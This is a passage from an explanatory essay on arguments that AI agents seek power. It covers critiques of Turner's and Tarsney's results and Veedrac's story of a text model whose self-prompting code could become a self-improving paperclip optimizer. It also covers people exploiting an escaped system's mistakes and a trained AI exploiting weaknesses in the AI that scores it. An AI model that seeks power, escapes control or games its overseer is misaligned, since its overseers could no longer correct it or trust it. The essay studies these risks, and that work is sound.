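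Thorstad also criticizes the method of counting reward functions. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could only count sheep, Turner's original theorem would imply that most reward functions favour entering the network and staying there. A sophisticated agent would probably treat these nearly identical states much like shutdown, in which case the number of states on each side would be a poor guide to what the agent will do. The retargetability result also counts rearrangements, so it has the same weakness.

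It can be hard to predict what an agent will do from its interest in power, even if it maximizes expected utility perfectly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes such an agent and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that an observer can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. Suppose one option lets an agent bring about A or B, and another C or D. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which it will choose. A third option that allows any of the four is at least as good as the others, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore expects the idea to be more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

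The main uncertainty in these arguments is what goals and opportunities the agent has, and moving it closer to optimal doesn't settle either. An optimal agent that cared enough about people's freedom would not take it away, while a much less capable agent with harmful goals might try.

### Strong optimization without a unified agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) argues that an AI system can be dangerous even if it doesn't start out as an agent. Its example is a text-prediction model with no memory between answers, no wants and no long-term plans. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

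In the story, the user doesn't run the program. If the user did, some of the new programs might respond to poor coordination by writing others to manage the work, eventually forming a self-improving system devoted to paperclips. The model would have produced this system without intending to, because it was good at finding answers that work and building an agent is an effective way to get paperclips. Veedrac concludes that being extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous options available, and that agents are merely the most convenient way to use them.

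Despite its title, Veedrac's argument doesn't need an optimal system. In the example, the model's first answer is obvious, and the program it writes calls the model by a guessed filename. Veedrac accepts that the generated code might crash, but says only one branch has to survive. To use invented numbers, if 100 branches each have an independent 5% chance of working, there is about a 99.4% chance that at least one works. Copies of one model often share blind spots, though, so the true chance could be much lower.

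A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post objected that the claim that agency is separate from optimization power is clearly false under any reasonable definitions. The story partly supports the objection, since the danger begins only once the user runs a program that pursues a goal. Veedrac grants that it is easier to avoid optimizing for the wrong thing when no agent is involved. But people may build agents anyway. Tarsney notes that developers can already embed language models in larger systems that plan and act, and there are strong economic reasons to do so.

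### Whether people could use an AI's mistakes

If people can foresee a dangerous system's mistakes, they may be able to use them to stop it. This is the most direct way that falling short of optimal behaviour could matter for safety.

KataGo's attackers found a mistake they could exploit, but they had advantages that people might lack in a real conflict, such as being able to lose many practice games without serious consequences. Developers can similarly test their own systems many times before release. People facing a system that had escaped their control might get only one attempt, and the system might have corrected the mistake by then.

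*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, warns that malicious people have an incentive to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. It also warns that when one AI scores another's behaviour during training, the AI being trained may learn to get high scores by exploiting a weakness in the scoring model instead of doing what its developers wanted.

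An AI overseer needs to be very hard to exploit, at least by the system it is checking. That system can be dangerous with far less skill than the overseer needs.
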